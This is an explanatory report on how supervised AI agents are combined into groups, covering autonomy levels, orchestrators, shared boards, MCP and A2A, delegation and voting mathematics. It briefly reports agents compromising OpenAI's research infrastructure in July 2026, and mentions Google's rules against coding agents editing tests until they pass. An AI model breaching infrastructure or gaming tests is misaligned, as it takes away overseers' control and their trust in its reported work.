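# Combining Supervised AI Agents into a More General System

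## What is a supervised AI agent, and what does it mean to combine many of them?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, and most such models can now also read images and screens. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps opening web pages, editing files, running code or filling in forms until it reaches the goal or a question only a person can settle. Human supervision means that people set the agent's goal, approve or review its actions, and can stop it.

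Researchers disagree about which systems count as AI agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI emphasizes the outcome, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes control, and counts a system as an agent when the language model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency of memory and intent over time. A calculator scores close to zero on all five, while a coding agent that works through the night scores fairly high on most.

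### The agent's cycle

The errands in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for the model of that name, include making an appointment at a motor vehicle office. Suppose a person asks an agent to book a licence renewal at the nearest office, on any weekday morning in the next two weeks. The agent first reads the request, today's date, the person's address, and the list of available tools, here a web browser and a calendar. The model then chooses an action, opening the office's booking page. The software around the model, which developers call a scaffold or harness, carries out that action and returns the resulting page to the model.

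The agent then repeats the cycle with new information. The page shows that the nearest office has no free slots until next month, so the agent tries the next nearest, which has one on Thursday at 9:40. It checks the calendar and finds a dentist's appointment at that time. It goes back, picks Friday, fills in the form and asks the person before submitting it, if they have set it up that way.

Nobody told the agent about a second office. An ordinary script would have failed at the first empty page, but the agent read the result of its action and chose a different action. The same loop can also carry a mistake forward, because the model may misread a date at one step and treat it as a fact at the next. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) warn in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that simple errors can compound over many steps when no person intervenes. For example, an agent that gets each step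 right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake finishes a 50-step task without error about 60% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 8%. Real agents can do better, since reading each result gives them a chance to notice mistakes.

### How much a person stays involved

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from capability, since a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a fairly weak one may run unattended if its task is simple enough. They also distinguish it from the range of things an agent can do. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day with nobody watching, has a lot of autonomy even though it can do very little. A developer who builds a stronger agent therefore still has to decide how much to involve the user.

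Scales of this sort are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. The framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role it leaves to the person.

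| Person's role | Who plans | What the person does | How the person can change course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The person | Runs the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it | Directs everything; the agent acts only on request |
| Collaborator | Both | Edits the agent's plan, takes some of the tasks, works alongside | Can take over the agent's part at any time |
| Consultant | The agent | Answers questions, states preferences, comments on drafts | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over |
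| Approver | The agent | Signs off consequential actions, supplies passwords, clears obstacles | Can refuse what the agent proposes |
| Observer | The agent | Reads the activity logs | Has an emergency off switch and nothing else |

To show how the five roles differ, Feng and colleagues apply each one to the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same. As operator, the person does the research and the agent gives minor help by suggesting search terms, summarising a report on request and completing lines of code.

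The other four roles are easiest to tell apart when the agent runs into an article or website it cannot open. An agent with a collaborator reports the problem, and the person decides whether to get the article or skip it. An agent with a consultant asks for sign-in details if only the person has them, and it also asks, unprompted, which parts of the literature deserve more attention. An agent with an approver asks for passwords at the login screens the person listed beforehand, and skips anything else it cannot open. An agent with an observer has nobody to ask, so it works around the problem and delivers a finished report. The consultant and approver roles can look alike because the agent contacts the person in both. But the agent may ask a consultant an open question about what the report should contain, whereas it asks an approver to accept or reject a format it has already picked.

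When an agent's action needs approval, nothing happens until a person says yes, whereas if the person only watches, the action goes ahead unless they notice the trouble, understand it and interrupt in time. A late interruption matters little for a draft that anyone can revise, but it may be useless for a bank transfer or a deleted database. Approving every action, however, uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who approve all day tend to stop reading what they approve. The approver in this scheme therefore signs off only consequential actions, though this leaves the agent with the awkward job of recognising which actions those are.

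The word "observer" also has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. An observer can only shut the agent down entirely, not correct its work. Someone who follows the work, pauses it and tells the agent to redo a step is acting as a consultant. An observer who set the goal and can shut the agent down still supervises it in a weak sense, so readers learn fairly little from the word "supervised" unless they also know the person's role.

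Much real work falls somewhere in the middle of the scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The success rate a company quotes for its agents may therefore partly reflect human help.

### What one agent can do, and what a group might add

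The evaluation nonprofit METR measures agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. By November 2026, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week, and it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). These models do less well on the jobs that colleagues give them. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the models as weaker at judgment than at coding.

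In this report, general intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means the ability to perform any task that people can routinely perform. This wording follows *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In September 2026, the company said that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI by that standard, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026).

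A system can meet one definition and not the other. OpenAI's requires better-than-human performance on most paid work, while DeepMind's, which is used here, requires only ordinary competence but allows no gaps. A system that beat professionals at most jobs but could not choose a sensible research question would therefore be AGI only under OpenAI's definition. There is some evidence of such gaps. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but a single clear failure is enough for a system to fall short of a definition that includes the word "any".

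The idea behind combining agents is that an ability which no single agent has may still exist in the group.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines what they return. In their example, it sends one worker to search for market news and company filings. Another worker extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a third looks for trends in those figures by running code. The orchestrator then writes the summary. None of the four agents in the example could have produced the analysis alone.

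The example is hypothetical and slightly dated, since a strong agent in late 2026 could probably write a passable report without help if it had search, the documents and a place to run code. The workers in the example lack partly skill and partly access, and a developer can often fix a lack of access by adding a tool. The argument for combining agents is stronger when no single agent can have all the skills and access a task needs. A model can take in only so much material at once, its training may suit one field and not another, and its owner may have good reasons to keep it away from certain systems. A top model is also an expensive way to do routine work that a cheap specialist does well enough. Tomašev and colleagues go much further and suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of this kind, which they call patchwork AGI.

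### Three kinds of pooling

A group of agents is two or more agents whose work depends on one another's. The five roles still apply in a group, because Feng and colleagues count anyone who makes the initial request, human or AI, as a "user". For example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which passes it to an agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. A person could therefore approve the actions of one agent that collaborates with several others. If every agent in a group waits for an operator, none of them acts. If every agent runs without involvement from anyone, the agents may hardly communicate, and people will find the group hard to steer or audit. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or many collaborating agents, to work better, though they argue this from the definitions and do not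 test it.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Pooling also takes quite different forms depending on how many principals the agents have and who controls the machinery that combines them.

Agents can work together inside one product, where a single developer writes their instructions, chooses their tools and decides which agent passes work to which. The customer may see only one assistant. All the agents serve that customer, and the developer can test them together before selling the product. The medical chatbot could be such a product.

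A larger pool forms when many of an organisation's staff start agents for their own purposes. In OpenAI's research organisation, a well-documented case, agents were running for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour by mid-August 2026, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. The Rundown AI gives an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. These figures measure activity and give little indication of the value of the output. A fleet is also not automatically a group. Twenty agents fixing unrelated bugs have only an employer in common, and they become a group when one agent's code is used in another's work.

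An organisation can stop the interactions within a fleet of agents even if nobody designed them in advance. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran the software containers for its training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

No one can do that for an entire open network, where agents belonging to many owners meet, perhaps without any earlier connection. When a traveller's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent over a room, their principals want different things, and no single developer has tested the two agents together. Such agents need a protocol, a shared standard for finding and messaging one another or using tools. Tomašev and colleagues name Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which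 handles messages between agents. They argue that standards like these let agents discover one another's skills, route tasks to whichever agent is best placed, or buy skills they lack. The traveller can supervise their own agent as closely as they like, but may have no way to find out whether anyone approves what the hotel's agent does.

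## How do agents divide a task and put the results back together?

A developer may decide in advance how to split a task among agents, an orchestrator may decide after reading the request, or the agents may decide among themselves. The split determines what each agent sees, and therefore which agents could notice a mistake.

### One wrong figure in a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a financial report produced by an orchestrator, Agent A, and its workers, Agents B, C and D. They give no numbers, but suppose the report is about a bicycle maker with revenue of $400 million in 2023, $440 million in 2024 and $462 million in 2025, and net income of $32 million, $33 million and $32 million in those years.

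| Agent | What it receives | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, the orchestrator | A person's request for a report on the company's last three years | The finished report |
| B, search | The company's name, the years, and an instruction to find its annual filings and recent news | Three filings and a short summary of the news |
| C, document reading | The three filings and a request for each year's revenue and net income | Six figures |
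| D, calculation | The six figures and the news summary | Growth rates, profit margins and a sentence on the trend |

If no agent makes a mistake, D finds that revenue grew by 10% and then by 5%, while net income fell from 8.0% of revenue to 7.5% and then 6.9%. A writes that the company is still growing but keeps less of each sale as profit.

Suppose C swaps two digits and returns the 2025 revenue as $426 million. D's code runs without error on the wrong number and calculates a 3% fall in revenue and a margin of 7.5%, the same as the year before. A then writes that sales are shrinking and profitability is steady. Both claims are false, but a reader couldn't tell from the wording.

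D has no copy of the filing, so it cannot look up the figure. D or A might suspect an error if B's news summary mentions record sales, but B may have left that out. A could have asked C for the quarterly revenues, say $110, $114, $117 and $121 million. These add up to $462 million, so a line of D's code would expose the mismatch. Or A could have asked for a page number with every figure. A verifier (an agent, program or person that checks a result before anyone uses it) could then compare the figure with the page. But someone has to plan these checks, because a group of four agents does not automatically include them.

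### Fixed pipelines

In a fixed pipeline, a developer chooses the steps and their order in advance, and each agent passes its output to the next. The search agent passes filings to the document-reading agent, which passes figures to the calculating agent, which passes results to an agent that writes them up. Information moves only forward, so if the calculating agent finds a figure odd, it can't ask the document-reading agent about it. Only checks that the developer placed between the steps can stop an error. The quarterly sum would be a natural check to add.

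Pipelines are predictable, and a developer can test each step separately. They suit a firm that produces the same report on 500 companies every quarter, but they work poorly for open-ended questions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) argues that nobody can set the steps of a research project in advance, because each finding changes what is worth looking for next.

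The order of work in a pipeline can also depend on the material. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) describes a pattern that Google calls Rewrite, for moving large codebases to a new form. Agents may start on a module only once everything it depends on compiles, and they must test their work against the unchanged test suite. Google wants these rules to stop agents from filling gaps with placeholders or editing the tests until they pass.

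### An orchestrator with workers

An orchestrator can change the plan halfway through. After seeing C's figures, A could send B back to find out why sales fell, and B would probably report that sales had not fallen. Because all the information passes through the orchestrator, it is a good place to catch errors, but one bad decision there affects every worker.

Anthropic built the research feature of its Claude assistant this way. A lead agent reads the person's question, plans an approach and saves the plan outside its working memory, because the system cuts that memory off at 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). It then creates several subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each a different part of the question. Each subagent searches, judges the results, adjusts its next search and eventually returns its findings. The lead agent combines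 these findings and decides whether to create more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the source documents to find the passage that supports each claim.

That last step would have a fair chance of exposing C's mistake, since the citation agent would look for $426 million in the filing and find $462 million. The agent would have more trouble checking the statement that sales fell by 3%, because that number appears in no document.

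Many of the early failures came from poor instructions. The lead agent would give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent would explore the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Early versions also created 50 subagents for simple queries, so the engineers added rules of thumb to the lead agent's instructions: one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. It took people trying the system to discover that the agents kept choosing web pages written to rank high in search results over academic papers that ranked lower. A lead agent that reads only its subagents' findings would have trouble noticing this.

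On Anthropic's own research evaluation, a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group split up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a group used about fifteen times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens, and Anthropic's engineers say that groups work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. The 90.2% is also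 a poor guide to late 2026 because the models are several generations old. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports a more recent analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which four agents needed about twice the total tokens of one agent for the same result but could in theory finish in half the time.

Even that saving depends on how long agents wait for one another. As of 2025, Anthropic's lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish before continuing. It could not redirect them while they worked, they could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could delay the whole job.

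### Why separate memories help, and what hand-overs lose

An agent's working memory is its context window, the amount of text its model can take in at once. Everything the agent reads and writes during a task takes up space there. B might read forty pages of news to produce five sentences. If one agent wrote the whole financial report, those forty pages would still be in its context while it calculated profit margins. With separate contexts, D sees the five sentences instead of the forty pages. Anthropic's engineers add that subagents with separate contexts explore more independently, so the group depends less on whichever lead one of them followed first.

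*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor uses groups of agents to build entire programs. Lin pictures a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small jobs at the leaves. A single agent has to move around the whole tree while keeping track of the goal, its current position and everything in between. It tends either to focus on the job in front of it and lose sight of the goal, or to keep the goal in mind and do the job badly. At Cursor, planner agents split up goals and leave all the coding to worker agents, which do no planning.

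Lin suspects that saving memory this way matters more than running the agents at the same time. Running the same agents one after another could test this. If the quality of the results did not drop, that would suggest that running them in parallel only saves time.

The drawback of narrow memories is that an agent cannot use information it never receives. Suppose a footnote in the 2025 filing explains that $20 million of the bicycle maker's revenue came from a rival it bought that year. A asks C for revenue, C returns $462 million, and D calculates growth of 5%. Without the purchase, revenue would have grown by less than half a percent, but C does not pass on the footnote from its memory, so the person reading the report never learns this. Checking each step would not reveal the problem, because every agent did its own step correctly.

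The purpose of a task can get lost in the same way. In the study of organisations, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without thinking about them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, arguing that current models comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety rule. If A delegates to B and B to C, a slight misunderstanding of what A wanted can therefore pass down the chain without any agent questioning it.

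Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of an "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can keep a junior crew member from speaking up. A very capable orchestrator may overestimate what a worker knows and explain too little. The worker may then be reluctant to object because its training rewards following instructions. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permissible but ambiguous, though asking about every vague phrase would have the same drawback as approving every action.

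Anthropic's engineers concluded in 2025 that groups of agents were a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another, and they included most coding in this. A year later Cursor was running hundreds of coding agents at once, so groups now suit more tasks than they did, but Cursor's agents also had a way to see one another's work.

### Equals sharing a message board or code store

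Agents can coordinate without an orchestrator through a message board that they can all read and write to. A person or agent posts the goal. Each agent chooses an unclaimed part of the task, posts that it is taking it, does the work and posts the result. Other agents build on that result or dispute it.

For the financial report, a shared board would put B and C in contact. If C posts $426 million and B has just read an article about record sales, B can object immediately. But the board also spreads a wrong figure to everyone at once, and reading it uses up some of the memory that separate contexts were supposed to save. An objection may also have no effect. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research by people and AI together, points out that a critic may identify a problem without having the authority to stop the work.

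In Google's coding environment Antigravity, the /swarm command starts a set of named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, according to Google's documentation page *Swarm (/swarm)*. A verifier agent checks their work, a job that agents of equal standing might otherwise leave to each other. Google still labels the feature a preview. Vercel, a web-hosting company, offers a similar experimental board where agents exchange context and coordinate tasks across different tools.

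In programming, the shared place is often the code itself. An agent saves a change to a common store, and the others work from the updated version. Git, the standard tool for this, sometimes makes programs wait for one another. These waits hardly matter to a single developer, but they make Git unworkable for hundreds of agents. An earlier group of Cursor's agents peaked at about 1,000 saved changes per hour on Git. Cursor then wrote its own store, which peaks at about 1,000 changes per second.

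Every change passes through this store, so collisions between agents first become visible there. Some clashes are harder to detect. Lin describes two planners that, with no information about each other, have the same concept built in two different ways. Each version may work and pass its tests, and problems may begin only when a later part of the program has to handle both. Cursor's system mixes arrangements, since planners direct the workers while all of them share the store. An orchestrator above both planners could have prevented their clash.

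### Several answers, then a vote or a debate

A developer can also give several agents the same piece of work. In the financial report, A could send the filings to three copies of C, which read them without exchanging information. A program then compares their three figures and keeps the most common one, so no agent makes the final decision.

If each of the three copies is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two will be right about 97% of the time. If one copy randomly swaps two digits, the other two will probably outvote it. But if the scan is smudged, all three may misread it in the same way because they are copies of the same model. A then receives a unanimous wrong answer and has more reason than before to trust it.

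Voting works for answers that a program can compare, such as a revenue figure, but is of little use for three essays on the company's prospects. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own over a few rounds, and leave the outcome to a final vote or a judge. If one agent reports revenue of $462 million and another reports $426 million, the first can cite the page where it found the figure so that the second can check it. Debate therefore helps most when evidence can settle the disagreement. Without such evidence, the agents may adopt the most confidently defended answer.

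When a program can test answers directly, a group of agents doesn't need to vote on them. Google's Antigravity has a second group feature called Teamwork, which Google (2026) describes as teams of agents that collaborate, critique and iterate over hours or days. KIberblick explains that the agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers that Google calls "falsifiers" determine which ones work. A falsifier may be a set of software tests, a simulator, the proof checker Lean 4, or a hardware counter that measures speed. If fifty agents attempt a proof and only one succeeds, a vote would discard the correct proof, but Lean would accept it and reject the others. Teamwork also gives each agent only the files and tools it needs for its part, to keep its context from drifting during tasks that last several days.

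### Bidding for tasks

An orchestrator can assign work sensibly only if it knows which agents are available and what they are good at. When it doesn't, it can invite agents to bid for the work. The computer scientist Reid Smith published the classic bidding procedure, the Contract Net Protocol, in 1980. He designed it for networks of cooperating computers, and used "manager" for the agent with a task to assign and "contractor" for the agent that takes it on.

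1. Announce: the manager sends out a short description of the task, the conditions a contractor must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Bid: each agent that is free and meets the conditions compares the announcements it has received and bids on the task that suits it best.
3. Award: the manager compares the bids, picks one and sends that agent the full task.
4. Report: the contractor does the work and returns the result, with interim reports if the task is long. It may also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

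Agents choose which tasks to bid for, and managers choose among the bids. In the financial report, A might announce that it needs figures from three scanned filings and ask for a price and a completion time. One agent offers to do it in two minutes for 40 cents, and another in ten minutes for 10 cents. A can't tell from these bids which agent is more likely to make a mistake such as swapping two digits.

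Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI models tend to be overconfident even when wrong, so a bidder's opinion of its own skill is weak evidence. They propose digital certificates of ability and contracts that tie payment to a definite method of checking the result. The contract should also protect the contractor, for example with compensation if the manager cancels the task. They prefer open markets to a central register of agents because they doubt a register could grow large enough. Agents built on language models can also negotiate the details in ordinary language before either side commits, which Smith's computers could not do.

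Tomašev and colleagues accept that below a certain level of complexity an agent should simply do the task, because negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking the result would take more time and money than the task is worth. Reading three filings is probably below that level.

### What the two main protocols standardise

To bid on tasks, agents from different makers must understand one another's messages. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is designed for this, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent's access to tools and data.

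Under MCP, the owner of a tool runs a small program, an MCP server, that lists the available tools with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent's model reads the list and picks a tool, the software around the model sends the request, and the server returns the result. A developer could then connect B to a database of company filings without writing special code for that database.

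Under A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address and how to sign in. Another agent can then send it a task, check whether the task is under way, waiting for information, finished or failed, and collect the result. Both agents can keep their memories and tools private. A could use A2A to send a task to another company's document reader, which could use MCP to open the filings.

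Each protocol began at a single company, and both now belong to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June.

A shared format does not ensure that the contents are clear or correct. Anthropic found that the descriptions of MCP tools varied widely in quality and that a bad one could lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach. Its engineers built an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Other agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Either protocol would also transmit C's $426 million, because a correctly formatted message can still contain a wrong number.

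### What a delegation has to specify

Delegation means handing over a task with the permissions and limits needed to do it. Anthropic's engineers found by trial and error that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues ask for more because they also consider agents that belong to strangers. They want the delegator to specify the worker's role, its resource limits, how often it reports, how someone will verify the result, what private data it may see, and what proof of ability it must show.

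They also want the delegator to decide how much freedom the worker has. Depending on the task, the worker may have to follow a narrow instruction exactly, or it may be free to set its own intermediate goals and delegate further. The limits should be tighter when nobody can undo the result, as with a financial trade or an email to someone outside the organisation.

Permissions should also expire. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that a human owner issues to one agent and that expires automatically after a fixed period. The owner can revoke it early if the agent misbehaves. With these requirements combined, C might receive the following instructions for reading the bicycle maker's filings.

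| Part of the delegation | What A specifies for C |
| --- | --- |
| Result | Revenue and net income for 2023 to 2025, in millions of dollars, with page numbers and any footnote that affects a comparison between years |
| Role and freedom | Extract figures only; do not interpret them or pass the work on |
| Resources | Read-only access to three filings; at most 50 cents of computing |
| Reporting | Once at the end, or immediately if a page is illegible |
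| Verification | Quarterly revenues must add up to the annual figure; a verifier opens every cited page |
| Privacy | Send nothing to outside services |
| Proof of ability | A record of accurate work on scanned accounts |
| Duration | One hour, or less if the owner revokes access |

Tomašev and colleagues add a rule for how finely to split a task, which they call "contract-first decomposition". A delegator should hand over a piece of work only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective or complicated to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the delegator should keep splitting the piece until each part can be checked with an available test.

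This works well for C's figures, but less well if the person wants to know whether to invest in the bicycle maker. A program can check many parts of that question, such as growth rates and debts, but the rest is a judgment about the future that no test can settle today. Tomašev and colleagues would have a person give feedback where success is a matter of preference, but a forecast is not quite a preference. The whole answer can also be wrong when every part has passed its check, as the footnote about the purchased rival shows. A can ask C for such footnotes, but only if A, or the developer who wrote A's instructions, already knows that they matter.

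## When do many agents do better than one?

One reason many agents can do better than one is that a majority vote can be more accurate than any single voter. Suppose eleven agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one agent's error doesn't change the chance of another's. The majority is right when at least six agents are, which happens about 75% of the time. With 101 such agents, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

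The French mathematician Condorcet published this result about juries in 1785. It also means that if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Voting strengthens whichever answer the agents lean towards, so it helps only on questions where they lean towards the right one.

An average score can hide this. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions it receives and 20% of the time on the rest, which contain some trap, so its overall score is 80%. A majority vote among eleven copies would almost always be right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones. The group would therefore also score about 80%, but would cost eleven times as much to run.

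In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voted on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models an equal vote may also explain some of the shortfall. Relying on the best model instead requires knowing in advance which one it is.

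### What correlated errors cost

Statisticians have a standard way to measure this loss. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors: 0 if their errors are independent, and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. The average of N independent results, each with variance v, has variance v/N. Correlation raises that variance to (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r). The effective number of agents is the number of fully independent agents that would give the same variance:

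N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this correction in the 1960s for surveys, where neighbours tend to give similar answers.

| Correlation r | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | Ceiling (1/r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but it makes 100 agents worth about 9 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 10. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority of 100 independent agents is right about 98% of the time and a majority of 9 about 73%. (The formula is exact for averages and only approximate for votes.)

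*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models share errors, and that they share more when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Using a better model for every agent in a group therefore improves each agent's answers, but may reduce the benefit of asking a second agent.

The formula treats r as fixed, although it may change as a group grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) models it as r = c/N^β, where c sets the level of correlation and β sets how fast it falls as agents join. The effective number of agents becomes N / (1 + c(N − 1)/N^β). If β is 0, the correlation never falls and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but only in line with N^β. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion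 to N.

Most of the tests used groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Each agent answered alone, then debated all the others for two rounds. On 724 hard multiple-choice questions, β was about 0 and c was 0.85, so the ceiling was about 1.2 agents. Thirty debating agents gave no more variety of answers than one. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, 30 agents that didn't see one another's work were worth about six, and debate reduced this to 1.8.

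These figures measure how varied the answers are, so thirty agents count as one even if they all give the right answer. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before the debate began, so the debate had little variety to remove. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents tended to get the same questions right, and by that measure they found a hard ceiling with or without debate.

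In a control, some agents reread only their own earlier answers instead of their peers', and they improved almost as much as the debaters. Within a group of identical models, most of the benefit of debate seems to come from reconsidering an earlier answer.

A developer can apply the law without building a large group. Values of c and β fitted on groups of up to five agents predicted the effective number for larger groups of up to 30, with an average error of 12% or less. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different families raised the ceiling. Most of the models were small, and all were much less capable than those of late 2026, so the law may carry over to newer models better than the fitted values of c and β do.

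### Long chains and the million-step result

Agents can settle a single question by voting, but most of their work takes many steps, and small errors compound, as section 1 described. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If a verifier checks every step, catches nine in ten errors and makes the agent redo the faulty steps, only about one step in 1,000 still goes wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises to about 90%.

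In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually managed five or six disks and nearly always failed with more.

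Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh agent, which received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. Several copies answered independently until one answer led every other by three votes, and the next agent started from that answer. The system threw away replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model even in 2025, the system made every move correctly.

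The arithmetic explains why such a small lead was enough. Let p be the chance that one vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. The right answer then wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99% and k is 3, the chance of a mistake at each step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million. A 100-step task then succeeds 99.99% of the time. A million-step task succeeds about a third of the time, but raising the required lead to four votes increases that to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per 1,000 moves, so a lead of three was enough.

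The agents have to vote at every step. If each agent played the whole game before voting, even with one error per 1,000 moves, in practice no attempt would be correct, so the agents would have no correct attempt to vote for.

The method also depends on mostly independent errors. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting, so the model was far more likely to err on some positions than on others. Discarding suspect replies helped mainly by reducing repeated errors on the same move.

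The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The agents received the correct strategy, the steps were clear from the start, and every step had exactly one right answer, which made votes easy to compare. An ordinary program of a few lines can solve it. Few real tasks come already divided like this, and section 2's question of whether to invest in the bicycle maker doesn't. The system can be described as a million agents or as one small model called more than three million times, and the difference is partly one of wording. The result is stronger evidence for small steps and frequent checks than for conversation between agents.

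### Giving one agent the same computation

Five agents that debate for three rounds produce fifteen answers, while the single agent in a typical comparison produces one. If the group scores higher, the extra computation may be the main reason, as with Anthropic's research system in section 2. An experimenter can test this by giving one agent the same amount of computation, either to think for longer or to answer many times and keep the most common answer. The test also matters to whoever pays for the agents, because they could spend the same money on one agent, which is easier to build.

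A fair comparison needs more than fifteen attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) points out that debating agents also use tokens to read one another's messages. If each answer is about as long as the question, a debate among five agents over three rounds uses as many tokens as 35 separate attempts.

*PACE* re-examines nine published studies. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, covers 14 pairings of a model with a test. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote over the five debaters' opening answers 74.7%. The discussion that followed those answers therefore used extra computation and lowered the score.

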